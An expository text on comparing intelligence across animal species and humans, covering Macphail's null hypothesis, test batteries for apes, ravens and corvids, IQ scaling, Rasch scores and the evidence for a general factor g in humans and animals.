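In a typical cross-species experiment, a researcher hides food under one of three cups while the animal watches, swaps two of the cups and lets the animal choose one. An animal that chooses at random finds the food a third of the time, so it has to score clearly above that to show that it followed the swap. One animal's score on a short test is weak evidence. In a test with two cups and six trials, for example, an animal that guesses gets five or more right about 11% of the time, so researchers test several animals of each species and compare the averages.

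A species' average score on a test can be low for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, write that a comparison is fair only if every animal can perceive the materials, can handle the apparatus and wants to take part. Most male marmosets cannot tell red from green, while most females can, so a test with red and green cups could make males seem less intelligent than females. Some experimenters use yellow and blue instead. Others test mouse lemurs, which are active at night, under infrared light.

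Motivation is harder to control than color. In one study, marmosets took the same easy memory test before and after a series of harder ones, and did worse the second time, probably because they had lost interest. Baboons and macaques are better at picking the larger of two amounts when the items are inedible tokens than when they are food. Chimpanzees find hidden food more readily when the experimenter competes with them for it than when the experimenter helps by indicating where it is. An animal's upbringing also matters. Orangutans that have had more contact with people solve more problems.

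### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail concluded that, humans aside, vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. Colombo and Scarf (2020) explain in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* that he denied both qualitative and quantitative differences. Two species differ qualitatively if one has a mental mechanism that the other lacks, and quantitatively if both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently, by learning faster or reaching a higher final score. On this view, a goldfish is as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Macphail exempted humans because he thought that only they have an inborn device for acquiring language. He thought that intelligence in other vertebrates consists mostly of forming associations between events.

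Macphail's main argument started from a problem that Bitterman had raised in 1965. Bitterman gave fish a reversal task, in which the rewarded choice switches each time the animal has learned it. Many animals adapt faster with each switch, but his fish did not. Bitterman saw that the fish might lack an ability, or that the test conditions might have held them back. He called such conditions contextual variables and gave as examples the demands on the senses and movement, hunger, and the appeal of the reward. Macphail added that nobody can list all of these variables, so nobody can show that they have ruled them all out.

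This argument supports suspending judgement more than it supports believing that the species are equally able. If an unnoticed contextual variable can create a false difference, it can also hide a real one by holding back the abler species. Macphail treated equality as the default, which at least made it clear what others had to show to disprove it. They had to find a kind of learning that one vertebrate species can manage and another cannot, even after a serious search for conditions that suit the second species.

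Macphail restated the hypothesis in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1987, and the journal printed mostly negative commentaries alongside it. Goldman-Rakic and Preuss called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Another commentator objected that without an agreed definition of intelligence that yields a quantitative scale, nobody can say whether quantitative differences exist. This objection is strong, but it applies equally to those who rank species. Macphail answered that he was an optimist, and that the failure to find differences might show that animal minds are not what people expected.

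### What pigeons can do under the right conditions

Colombo and Scarf reviewed later research and found several apparent gaps between pigeons and monkeys that closed when experimenters changed the conditions. One gap was in tests of whether animals grasp the idea of sameness. An animal sees a sample shape, responds to it, and then has to pick the matching shape from a pair. If it has learned to "pick the same one", it should also succeed with shapes it has never seen. Monkeys did, but early studies found no good evidence that pigeons could.

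Later experimenters required pigeons to peck the sample 20 times before the other shapes appeared, which made it harder for the birds to treat the whole display as one picture. They also trained the birds with three shapes instead of two. With *n* shapes there are 2*n*(*n* − 1) possible displays, so two shapes give 4 displays and three give 12. A pigeon can memorize the correct response to each of 4 displays without noticing that anything matches, but memorizing 12 is harder. Under these conditions, pigeons did as well as monkeys with a new color and a new shape, but both species did poorly with two new shapes.

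In another task, pigeons and monkeys learned to touch five pictures in a fixed order, A to E. Experimenters then showed them two pictures at a time. Monkeys got every pair in the right order, but pigeons only guessed at the pairs from the middle of the list: B and C, B and D, C and D. It looked as if monkeys remembered the whole list while pigeons had learned only which picture came first and which came last. Colombo and Scarf suspected that the sudden change from lists to pairs had confused the birds. They trained four pigeons on a four-picture list, then mixed 4 trials with only B and C into each session of 36 list trials. All four birds did very well over 16 such trials.

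Colombo and Scarf agree with Macphail that nonhuman species do not differ qualitatively in intelligence, but conclude that, contrary to his view, they do differ quantitatively. Monkeys, for example, need one response to the sample and two training shapes to learn the matching rule, while pigeons need 20 pecks and three shapes. Colombo and Scarf propose that the main difference in intelligence between species is how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the conditions, because an animal that can learn under many arrangements is more flexible.

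That proposal would give a rough scale, but the number of adjustments depends on the procedure the experimenter starts with. A procedure that suits monkeys will need more changes for pigeons, and the reverse might be true of one designed for pigeons. Results from the matching task are also hard to reconcile with the old ladder, because honeybees learned the rule and applied it across different senses, which no experiment has shown in a non-human primate.

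*The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduced a collection of papers about Macphail's hypothesis, covering animals from spiders and eels to parrots and monkeys. Almost all the contributors accepted Macphail's claim that there are no qualitative differences between species, but most rejected his claim that there are no quantitative ones. The contributors had chosen to write for an issue about Macphail, so their agreement does not show what the field as a whole thinks. Some also pointed out that failing to find a difference is weak evidence of equality, especially when few animals are tested, and recommended Bayesian methods, which can measure how strongly the data favor equality.

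### One battery for apes, children and ravens

A test battery can show whether a species does well in general or only on certain tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks covered space (following hidden food), quantities (choosing the larger amount) and causes (picking a tool that works). The social tasks covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and reading another's gaze or intentions.

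On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees averaged about 68% correct, and the orangutans averaged 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74%, while both ape species scored between 33% and 36%. Herrmann and colleagues argued that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people. They concluded that humans are not simply apes with more general intelligence, because that should have given the children an advantage on the physical tasks too.

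On these two averages, the children dominate both apes. But the experimenters were human, so the children read the gaze and gestures of their own species while the apes read those of another. This can matter. Ravens begin to follow another raven's gaze at around eight weeks old but don't follow a human's until seven weeks later, so a test with a human experimenter would miss the ability during those weeks. The chimpanzees were also about ten years old on average, so the study compares nearly grown apes with toddlers and cannot show how adults of the two species compare.

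Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens. The birds took nine physical and six social tasks at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months. One bird dropped out during the second round. Since ravens have no hands, they chose by pecking a cup or pointing with the beak through wire mesh. Pika and colleagues then compared the scores with those of the chimpanzees and orangutans in the earlier study.

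The ravens did about as well as the apes on quantities and on the tasks about gaze and intentions, slightly worse on causes and communication, and much worse on space. Their scores changed little between four and sixteen months. In the study's statistical model, a chimpanzee's odds of choosing correctly on the spatial tasks were about 4.5 times a raven's, and an orangutan's were about 2.5 times a raven's. The test of whether the gap between species varied between kinds of task gave a *p*-value of 0.059, which Pika and colleagues call significant although it is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

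The similarities are less certain than the title suggests. On causal tasks, a chimpanzee's odds of success could be anywhere from slightly lower than a raven's to about 2.5 times as high, given the model's margin of error. Eight ravens are too few to narrow that range, but their results show that an animal can pass many of these tests without a large, ape-like brain.

The poor spatial scores are surprising, because ravens survive partly by hiding food and finding it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food. If so, it is unclear why this lowered their spatial scores so much and their quantity scores so little. Researchers can explain away almost any low score by naming a contextual variable afterwards, so they need to change the suspected condition and test again, as Colombo and Scarf did with their pigeons.

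Results from other species on versions of the same battery are more mixed. Macaques and baboons scored close to the great apes. Four species of parrot performed at chance on every scale, although earlier studies had found impressive abilities in parrots. The ravens worked with the two people who had raised them, whereas the parrots were tested by people who had not raised them. That may explain part of the gap between parrots and ravens, but nobody can tell how much without raising both the same way.

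### Self-control in 36 species

MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested fewer abilities in many more species. They gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species (23 primates, 6 other mammals and 7 birds). In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end, and the experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube. The animal passes if it goes round to an open end, and fails if it reaches straight for the visible food and bumps into the wall. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food in container A, then watches the experimenter move it to container B. The animal fails if it searches anywhere but B.

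Great apes did best overall. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, doubted that absolute brain size would still predict the scores once more birds were included. They repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, all members of the crow family, and gave each bird ten trials. Here are their results beside some of MacLean and colleagues' scores:

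| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Orangutan | 377.4 | 99.1% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Capuchin monkey | 66.6 | 95.9% |
| Bonobo | 341.3 | 95% |
| Coyote | 85.2 | 95% |
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80% |
| Grey wolf | 127.1 | 77.3% |

Jackdaws scored higher than gorillas, although a gorilla's brain is about 94 times as large. Kabadayi and colleagues found that brain size predicted scores among birds, but it clearly doesn't work as a single scale for birds and mammals.

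Ravens and chimpanzees both scored 100% in the table, but this does not establish that they have equal self-control, because a harder version of the task might separate them. Small samples also make the top of the ranking uncertain. If ravens' true success rate were 95%, like that of bonobos, and each trial was independent, five birds would get all 50 trials right in about one of every 13 experiments.

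An animal can also score low because it is unfamiliar with transparent objects. Zebra finches, two kinds of sparrow and orange-winged amazon parrots all improved over the ten trials, which suggests that they were learning how the tube worked. The crows, ravens and jackdaws had encountered transparent surfaces since they were young. Some of their few errors did not look like failures of restraint, because the bird nudged the tube or seemed to be inspecting how it was attached. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* (2018) attributes differences in performance to the size of the apparatus. For a fair comparison, MacLean and colleagues would have had to match that size to each animal's body.

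It is also debatable whether the tube task measures self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, disputes that the results reveal how self-control evolved. Psychologists usually reserve the term for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later, and Kabadayi and colleagues prefer the term "motor self-regulation" for the skill the tube task requires. The two skills may be related, but species could rank differently on each. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) questions whether the tube task measures their restraint properly.

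The A-not-B results are even less reliable. Each animal had one test trial, compared with ten for the cylinder. The middle one of the three containers never held food, so an animal that searched there failed even though it had no habit of looking there to resist. New Caledonian crows did better on this task after training to follow the movements of human hands, which suggests that some failures came from not watching the experimenter closely. In a reanalysis of the scores, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) finds that only monkeys and apes did better than chance, and presents this as evidence that only they can suppress such impulses. But crows, ravens and jackdaws succeeded with the cylinder, which makes that conclusion doubtful, at least if both tasks measure the same skill.

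### When practice changes the winner

Training can reverse a ranking even when the two species have similar eyes and hands. *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) compared a young chimpanzee called Ayumu with university students. Five numerals appeared briefly at scattered places on a touchscreen, then turned into white squares. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced. When the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, Ayumu got about 80% of the trials right and the students about 40%. A person can't move their eyes around the screen in that time, so the players had to take in the numerals almost at a glance.

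This result compared a trained chimpanzee with untrained people, though many took it to mean that young chimpanzees have better memories than humans. Ayumu had practised with numerals on a touchscreen for a long time, and the students had not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise the same task in *Memory for the Order of Briefly Presented Numerals in Humans as a Function of Practice*, and their accuracy rose to match Ayumu's. It remains remarkable that a chimpanzee can do the task at all, but a sample of one chimpanzee and two people can't show which species would be better on average after equal practice.

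### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a mind can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar of her language. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone applies the distinction to studies that compare people with image-recognition programs. He argues that a difference in performance may be due only to the different limits each works under. For example, people see sharply only near the center of their gaze, while a program may receive the whole picture in full detail. He recommends giving machines human limits, giving humans the machine's limits, or adapting the task so that each faces an equivalent problem.

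His advice also applies to animals. Making pigeons peck the sample 20 times adapts the task to a bird that otherwise treats the display as one picture. Giving students weeks to practice with the numerals removes a disadvantage that Ayumu did not have. In both cases, the procedures for the two species looked less alike in the fairer test than in the original, because one species received something the other already had or did not need.

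It is less clear what "equal practice" means. Experimenters could give each species the same number of trials, which measures how fast it learns, or train each until it stops improving, which measures how well it can eventually do. The two methods may rank the same species differently. Macphail's definition of a quantitative difference includes both measures. Instructions also complicate the comparison. In one study, infant chimpanzees needed 816 trials to learn to match shapes with about 85% accuracy. A person can learn the rule from one spoken sentence, but that shows the value of language more than any human gift for learning by trial and error. Testing without instructions would compare trial-and-error learning, while testing with them would compare how well each species does with all its abilities. Both are reasonable things to measure, and they can also give different rankings.

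An animal can also score well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose an animal learns from separate pairs that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E. It then sees B and D together for the first time and picks B. It could have worked out the order, but Colombo and Scarf describe a simpler explanation, the Binary Sampling Model. A third of the time, the animal treats the new pair as B and C and chooses B, because B beat C. Another third of the time, it treats the pair as C and D and avoids D, so it picks B. The rest of the time it guesses. It therefore picks B with probability 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6, or about 83%, which is close to what many animals actually score. Pigeons and monkeys both pass the test, but that doesn't show that either works out the order. One species may also reason while the other uses the shortcut, so species with equal scores may still differ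 in ability.

### General ability or minds tied to bodies

Despite these problems, scores from many different tests might still agree on which species are more able. In *Do Some Taxa Have Better Domain-General Cognition than Others?* (2006), Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson pooled published experiments that gave the same procedure to different groups of primates. Groups that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on others, great apes did best overall, and no group stood out as a specialist in one kind of task. Deaner and colleagues later compared this estimate of general ability with brain measures. The estimate concerns differences between groups of species, so it would not by itself imply a general factor among individuals of one species.

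This is good evidence against Macphail, at least within primates. Poor color vision should lower scores on some tests and clumsy fingers on others, but neither should put the same animals near the bottom of many unrelated tests. A contextual variable that affects every test is harder to rule out. An animal at ease with people will probably do better on almost any test a person gives it, and Schubiger and colleagues warn that such influences can produce the same correlations as general ability. They still accept that primates differ in general ability, with lemurs and lorises scoring lowest and apes highest. That order also matches how closely related the animals are to humans, who designed the tests, so it would be more convincing if researchers found it with tasks that didn't favor apes for their similarity to humans.

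Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that intelligence can't be separated from bodies, because an animal's senses and ways of moving are part of how it thinks. They therefore reject the attempt to remove the effects of senses and movement and compare the intelligence that is left. Macphail expected this to leave no difference between species, while Deaner and colleagues expected a difference to remain. Barton and Barrett compare the search for a single brain measure of intelligence to judging every engine by its cylinders, although some engines drive cars and others drive aircraft. They think even this analogy is too generous to the search, since a vehicle's acceleration is at least a real property that anyone can measure directly.

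The body also affects test results in animals much closer to us than the octopus. When an experimenter performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three primate species, their responses depended partly on whether the species had opposable thumbs. Human infants who fail the A-not-B task can pass it if someone puts weights on their arms at the right moment, or stands them up instead of sitting them down. Posture should make no difference if the task measured only the infant's mental picture of where the object is. Brain anatomy also makes it hard to separate perception from cognition. Compared with a macaque's, the later visual areas of the human cortex have expanded far more than the first visual area, and they also take part in working memory and in handling numbers.

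A defender of general ability could reply that weights on a baby's arms change its performance but not its competence. Barton and Barrett would say that the competence belongs to the whole baby, arms included. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what researchers should expect when they adjust a test. If an underlying ability can be separated from the body, the scores of different species should approach stable values as researchers remove obstacles. If it can't, each adjustment creates a new task, and there is no reason to treat one version as the true measure.

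Pigeons and monkeys offer some support for separation. After the experimenters adjusted the matching task, the two species succeeded with the same kind of new material and failed with the same kind, despite very different bodies and more than 300 million years of separate evolution. But this is one task, and Barton and Barrett accept that different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. Their objection is stronger for the octopus. Most of its neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm continues to explore, so it isn't obvious which part of the animal solved a problem. An experimenter could still rank octopuses and ravens by how often they open a given box, but calling this a ranking of intelligence would require evidence that the same ability helps each of them with other problems.

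## IQ and the general factor

Comparing people with each other avoids many of the problems of comparing species. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test has hands, understands the instructions and knows what a test is. Psychologists have therefore developed a single scale further for humans than for any other group of minds.

### From mental age to IQ

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published their first intelligence test in 1905, to identify Paris schoolchildren who needed special teaching. In the 1908 version, they grouped the problems by the age at which most children could solve them. A child who could solve the problems for eight-year-olds but not those for nine-year-olds had a mental age of eight, whatever the child's real age. The German psychologist William Stern later proposed dividing mental age by real age, and Lewis Terman of Stanford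 University multiplied the result by 100 to get an "intelligence quotient", or IQ.

On Terman's formula, a 10-year-old with an IQ of 150 performed like a typical 15-year-old, so 150 really was half as much again as 100. But the formula fails for adults. Average scores stop rising around the end of adolescence, so a 40-year-old who performs like a typical 20-year-old would have an IQ of 50. Terman avoided this by treating everyone over 16 as if they were 16.

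In 1939 the American psychologist David Wechsler dropped the division. A modern IQ shows where a person ranks among people of the same age. The publisher gives the test to a large sample, finds what share of each age group falls below each raw score, and converts that share into a position on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If *z* is the number of standard deviations above the mean, IQ = 100 + 15*z*. An IQ of 115 is higher than about 84% of people's, and an IQ of 130 is higher than about 98%. About one person in 2,300 has an IQ above 150.

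Someone with an IQ of 150 is therefore 3.33 standard deviations above average, but that doesn't make them 50% more intelligent than average. The mean of 100 comes from the old quotient, and a publisher could pick any other. With a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, which the PISA school tests originally used, the same person would score 833 and an average person 500, so the first would seem two-thirds more intelligent. With a mean of 0, the ratio of their scores would be undefined.

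The equal spacing of IQ points is partly a convention. About 34% of people have IQs between 100 and 115, but fewer than 1% have IQs between 135 and 150. Both ranges span 15 points because test publishers adjust the scores to fit a bell curve, and nobody has shown that the two ranges cover equal differences in ability. IQ is therefore closer to an ordinal scale than to an interval scale.

IQ also compares people only with others of their own age. A seven-year-old with an IQ of 120 solves fewer problems than an adult with an IQ of 100, so IQ does not place even all humans on a single scale. It also cannot show whether people in general are getting better at the tests. In many countries, raw scores rose during the twentieth century by the equivalent of about three IQ points per decade, but the average IQ stayed at 100 because test publishers kept resetting it using new samples.

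### Scores with equal steps

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch found a way to build scores that do not depend on a person's place in an age group. In his model, published in 1960, each person has an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, both on the same scale, and the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *θ*))

The odds of success, *P*/(1 − *P*), are then *e*^(*θ* − *b*). The steps are equal in the sense that raising someone's ability by a fixed amount multiplies their odds by the same factor on every question, easy or hard.

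The Woodcock-Johnson battery, a set of American tests for people from age two to old age, reports children's and adults' results on a single scale of this kind, in units called W scores. Its makers set 500 as the average performance of ten-year-olds and chose the unit so that a gain of 20 points multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine. A person whose W score equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. Someone 10 points higher gets it right 75% of the time, and someone 20 points higher 90%. In this sense, a child who goes from 440 to 460 has gained as much as one who goes from 500 to 520.

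W scores have no true zero, so a score of 550 does not mean 10% more ability than a score of 500. Rasch's model can also be rewritten with *A* = *e*^*θ* as the measure of ability and *D* = *e*^*b* as the difficulty, which makes the probability of success *A*/(*A* + *D*). Every prediction stays the same, but a gain of 20 W points now means nine times the ability, and equal steps on the old scale become unequal on the new one. We cannot tell from the data which version measures "real" ability. Under either version, a person who gains 20 W points has nine times the odds of answering any of these questions correctly, which is a precise claim but much narrower than "nine times as intelligent".

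Rasch's model also requires questions to have the same order of difficulty for everyone. This may be roughly true of people, but it could easily fail between species. If squirrels find it easier to remember a hundred burial sites than to sort shapes by a rule, and people find the reverse, no single set of difficulties fits both. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that abilities estimated with models of this family are relative to the population that supplied the answers, so they aren't properly comparable with estimates from another population, even if both took the same tests.

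### Spearman's discovery

A single score for a battery of tests means little if the tests rank people in unrelated ways. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in Classics also tended to do well in French, English and mathematics, and even at telling musical pitches apart. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, put the average correlation between different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and note that most people underestimate how strongly such abilities are correlated.

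Spearman explained the correlations with a general factor, *g*, that affects every test, plus something specific to each one. If test *i* has a correlation of *λ*ᵢ with the factor (its "loading"), and nothing else connects the tests, then the correlation between tests *i* and *j* is *λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ. With three tests, the loadings can be calculated from the correlations. Suppose tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56, tests 1 and 3 at 0.48, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.42. Then *λ*₁² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the first test has a loading of 0.8, and the other two have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6. With more tests, usually no set of loadings fits perfectly, so a computer finds the set that comes closest.

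With correlations this high, the choice of tests in a battery matters little. If two batteries have ten tests each, with none in common, and every pair of the twenty tests correlates at 0.5, then total scores on the two batteries correlate at 0.91. If scores also follow a bell curve, the batteries put about 86% of pairs of people in the same order. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y would rank most pairs of humans the same way, but would order about one pair in seven differently.

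Dominance, where one person outscores another on every test, remains uncommon. On a battery of ten tests, it would occur in 2 out of 11 randomly chosen pairs of people, compared with 1 in 512 if the tests were independent.

### What the percentages mean

Researchers often summarise the strength of *g* by the percentage of variance that one component explains. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person, when the squares of the weights add up to 1. If each of *n* tests has a variance of 1, the total variance is *n*. If all the tests correlate at a positive *r*, the best weights are equal, and the weighted sum has a variance of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Its share of the total is therefore

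(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For four tests that correlate at 0.5, this gives 2.5/4, or 62.5%. At a correlation of 0.2 it still gives 40%. The share depends heavily on the number of tests:

| Correlation between tests | 3 tests | 4 tests | 12 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.07 | 38% | 30% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 40% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 62.5% | 54% |

*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (Rochais, Schradin and Pillay, 2023) describes *g* as a factor that loads positively on every task and explains more than 30% of the variance. With four tests, a correlation of about 0.07 between each pair is enough to pass 30%, and with three tests, no correlation is needed. Requiring positive loadings is a better safeguard, but not a strong one, because four unrelated tests would all have loadings with the same sign by chance in one study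 out of eight.

Human test batteries meet a much stricter standard than this. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, write that full IQ tests typically include 11 to 17 measures and that one factor accounts for about half the variance. The formula gives a similar figure for that many tests at the correlations Gignac and Szodorai report. But human results can also be weak. *Cognitive Test Scores in UK Biobank* analysed short computerised tests from a health study of nearly half a million Britons. Four of the tests had an average correlation of only about 0.19 when all were scored in the same direction, yet the first component explained 39.93% of the variance.

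Some studies use factor analysis, which counts only the variance that tests share and so gives lower percentages than principal components. If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, a single common factor explains exactly *r* of the total variance. Four tests correlated at 0.2 therefore give 20% by factor analysis and 40% by principal components. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same method and number of tests.

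### Explanations of the correlations

Spearman thought a common cause produced the correlations, and he called it mental energy. Later psychologists preferred causes they could measure. Gignac and Szodorai describe Arthur Jensen's view that how fast the brain processes information may play a large part. They also describe Mike Anderson's theory that verbal and spatial abilities have separate mechanisms but both depend on a shared basic one, which runs faster in some people than in others.

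Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the correlations can arise without a common cause. Suppose the mind contains many small, independent processes, and each test uses a random share of them. If test *i* uses *p*ᵢ of the processes and test *j* uses *p*ⱼ, the share used by both is *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ, and the expected correlation between the tests is √(*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ). Two tests that each use half of the processes correlate at 0.5. The formula has the same form as Spearman's *λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ, with √*p*ᵢ as the loading, so a table of correlations that fits one theory will also fit the other.

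Recent theories of overlap are more specific about the processes. Flaim and Blaisdell describe one in which tests share components such as working memory, attention and processing speed. Kovacs and Conway propose another, in which weakness in one ability limits performance on tests of many others.

A third explanation, which the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in 2006, is that abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary reads more easily, and reading then adds to the vocabulary. In their model, each ability *x*ᵢ has its own limit *K*ᵢ, and the other abilities raise the level at which it settles:

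*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. If two abilities have limits that vary equally and independently, and each helps the other by the same amount *m*, their final levels correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²). With *m* = 0.2 the correlation is 0.38, although nothing connected the two abilities at the start.

Training studies bear on these theories. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who practised repeating strings of digits. A typical adult manages about seven digits, but after some 250 hours the students reached 68 and 82, and one later reached 106. Such improvements rarely carry over to other tasks, and a study by Norris and colleagues found that practice with digits did not even help people remember letters. If abilities helped each other strongly throughout life, training one should improve others more than this. But most training studies last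 weeks or months, and van der Maas's theory is mainly about years of childhood, so the results count against a simple version of it more than against the theory as a whole.

Testing the same people repeatedly gives some support to the idea of a common cause. In a study by Schmiedek and colleagues, 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. On days when a person's working memory was better than usual, their memory for events tended to be better too, although the correlations were weaker than those between people. A good night's sleep could improve both, and the causes of day-to-day changes in one person may not be the causes of differences between people.

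The explanations have different consequences for a scale of minds. If *g* comes from a single cause such as processing speed, researchers could try to measure that cause in other animals. If it comes from overlap or mutual help, *g* summarizes many abilities, as a price index summarizes many prices, and a different kind of mind may have no single quantity to look for.

### The search for *g* in animals

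In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. The tasks included reaching around a transparent barrier for food, learning a reversed rule, telling numbers apart and catching a raisin on a swinging cable tie. Not every monkey took every task, and the scores were too coarse for ordinary correlations, so the researchers ranked the monkeys on each task and fitted a statistical model in which one general ability influenced all the ranks.

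The loadings ran from 0.25 for the swinging raisin to 0.54 for the A-not-B task. Squaring each loading gives the share of variance in that task's scores that *g* explains, which ranged from 6% to 29% and averaged about 13%. Banerjee and colleagues emphasise that the margins of error for the loadings all exclude zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model calculates each loading as the square root of a share of variance, so none could have been negative.

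Their other check is more informative. The estimates of general ability correctly predicted which of two monkeys did better in 64.5% of the comparisons that were not ties. When the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers, only 2.4% of 10,000 simulations did better. So something probably affected performance on many of the tasks, but it could have been age. The monkeys were 3 to 17 years old, and if old monkeys are slower or less attentive at everything, scores on different tasks will correlate for that reason. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing each person only with others of the same age.

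Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they call relatively weak support for general intelligence. They also warn that factor analysis and similar methods can give spurious results when misused. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, cite a reanalysis and extension of the same data that found a general factor explaining 30% of the variance. The two conclusions differ little, since a weak average correlation can easily produce a factor of that size.

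The average correlation in animals is almost the same as the average for the four UK Biobank tests, even though *g* is well established in people. Unreliable tests may explain much of why the correlations are weak in both cases. If a test gives different results each time the same animal takes it, its scores can't correlate strongly with anything. For two tests with the same reliability, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by that reliability. With a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.46, about as high as in humans, would shrink to roughly 0.185.

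Several animal tests probably are that noisy. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, found mostly weak correlations between similar tasks. If a pheasant's score on one color task barely predicts its score on another, one cannot expect it to predict the bird's score in a maze much better.

*The Comparative Analysis of Intelligence* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2020) reviewed the animal studies and found inconsistent results, with evidence for some similarities to humans. Scores on different tests correlate positively in every human battery, but not in every animal one. Song sparrows showed two factors instead of one. Rochais and colleagues report that mynas and Florida scrub-jays that learned a rule quickly tended to be slow to learn its reversal. *A Modular Mind?* describes a study of chimpanzees in which a single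 factor could not account for the differences between individuals.

In their later study, Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, reversing a rule, remembering a sample and reacting quickly. Analyzing all four tasks together produced two components, and neither had positive loadings from all four tasks. When they left out reaction time, every remaining task loaded positively on the first component. They had reason to exclude it, since they could not separate how long a pigeon took to decide from how long it took to peck. Still, whether these pigeons have something like *g* depends on whether the battery includes reaction time.

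The evidence is best for laboratory mice. Several experiments using the same five learning tasks found positive correlations between all the tasks and a first factor that explained 38% to 43% of the variance. If that factor was a principal component, the average correlation was roughly 0.23 to 0.29. But all five tasks involved learning, and *General cognitive performance declines with female age* cautions that tasks that share one mechanism can produce an apparent *g* without any general ability. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treats the common factor it found in dogs as only a statistical construct until other evidence justifies calling it intelligence.

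One such check is whether the factor predicts anything outside the tests, as IQ predicts education and health in people. Rochais and colleagues tested 143 wild striped mice in a South African semi-desert and tracked their survival through the dry season. Mice that were better at solving problems and at resisting futile reaches for food survived longer, but a composite measure of general intelligence did not account for survival. Natural selection in this population seems to have favoured particular abilities rather than a high overall score.

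### Why *g* does not join species on one line

Even if future studies found a *g* in mice as strong as the one in humans, the two species would not share a scale. Before extracting a factor, a researcher converts every score into its distance from the group's average, so the average human and the average mouse both score zero. If every mouse solved twice as many problems, the correlations, the loadings and the percentage of variance that *g* explains in mice would not change.

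Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues reanalysed honeybees' performance on three learning tasks that used colors and found a general factor that explained 46.8% of the variance, compared with 45.9% in a large analysis of human studies. The samples were tiny (about 29 bees), and the researchers stress the need for replication. Even if the figure is right, it means only that bees that are good at one task tend to be good at the others, and it doesn't measure how good they are.

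Jensen argued that *g* exists only as a pattern in the differences between people, so it is not a psychological process, which can be studied in one person. A planet populated by exact copies of one genius would have no *g*, because everyone would have the same abilities.

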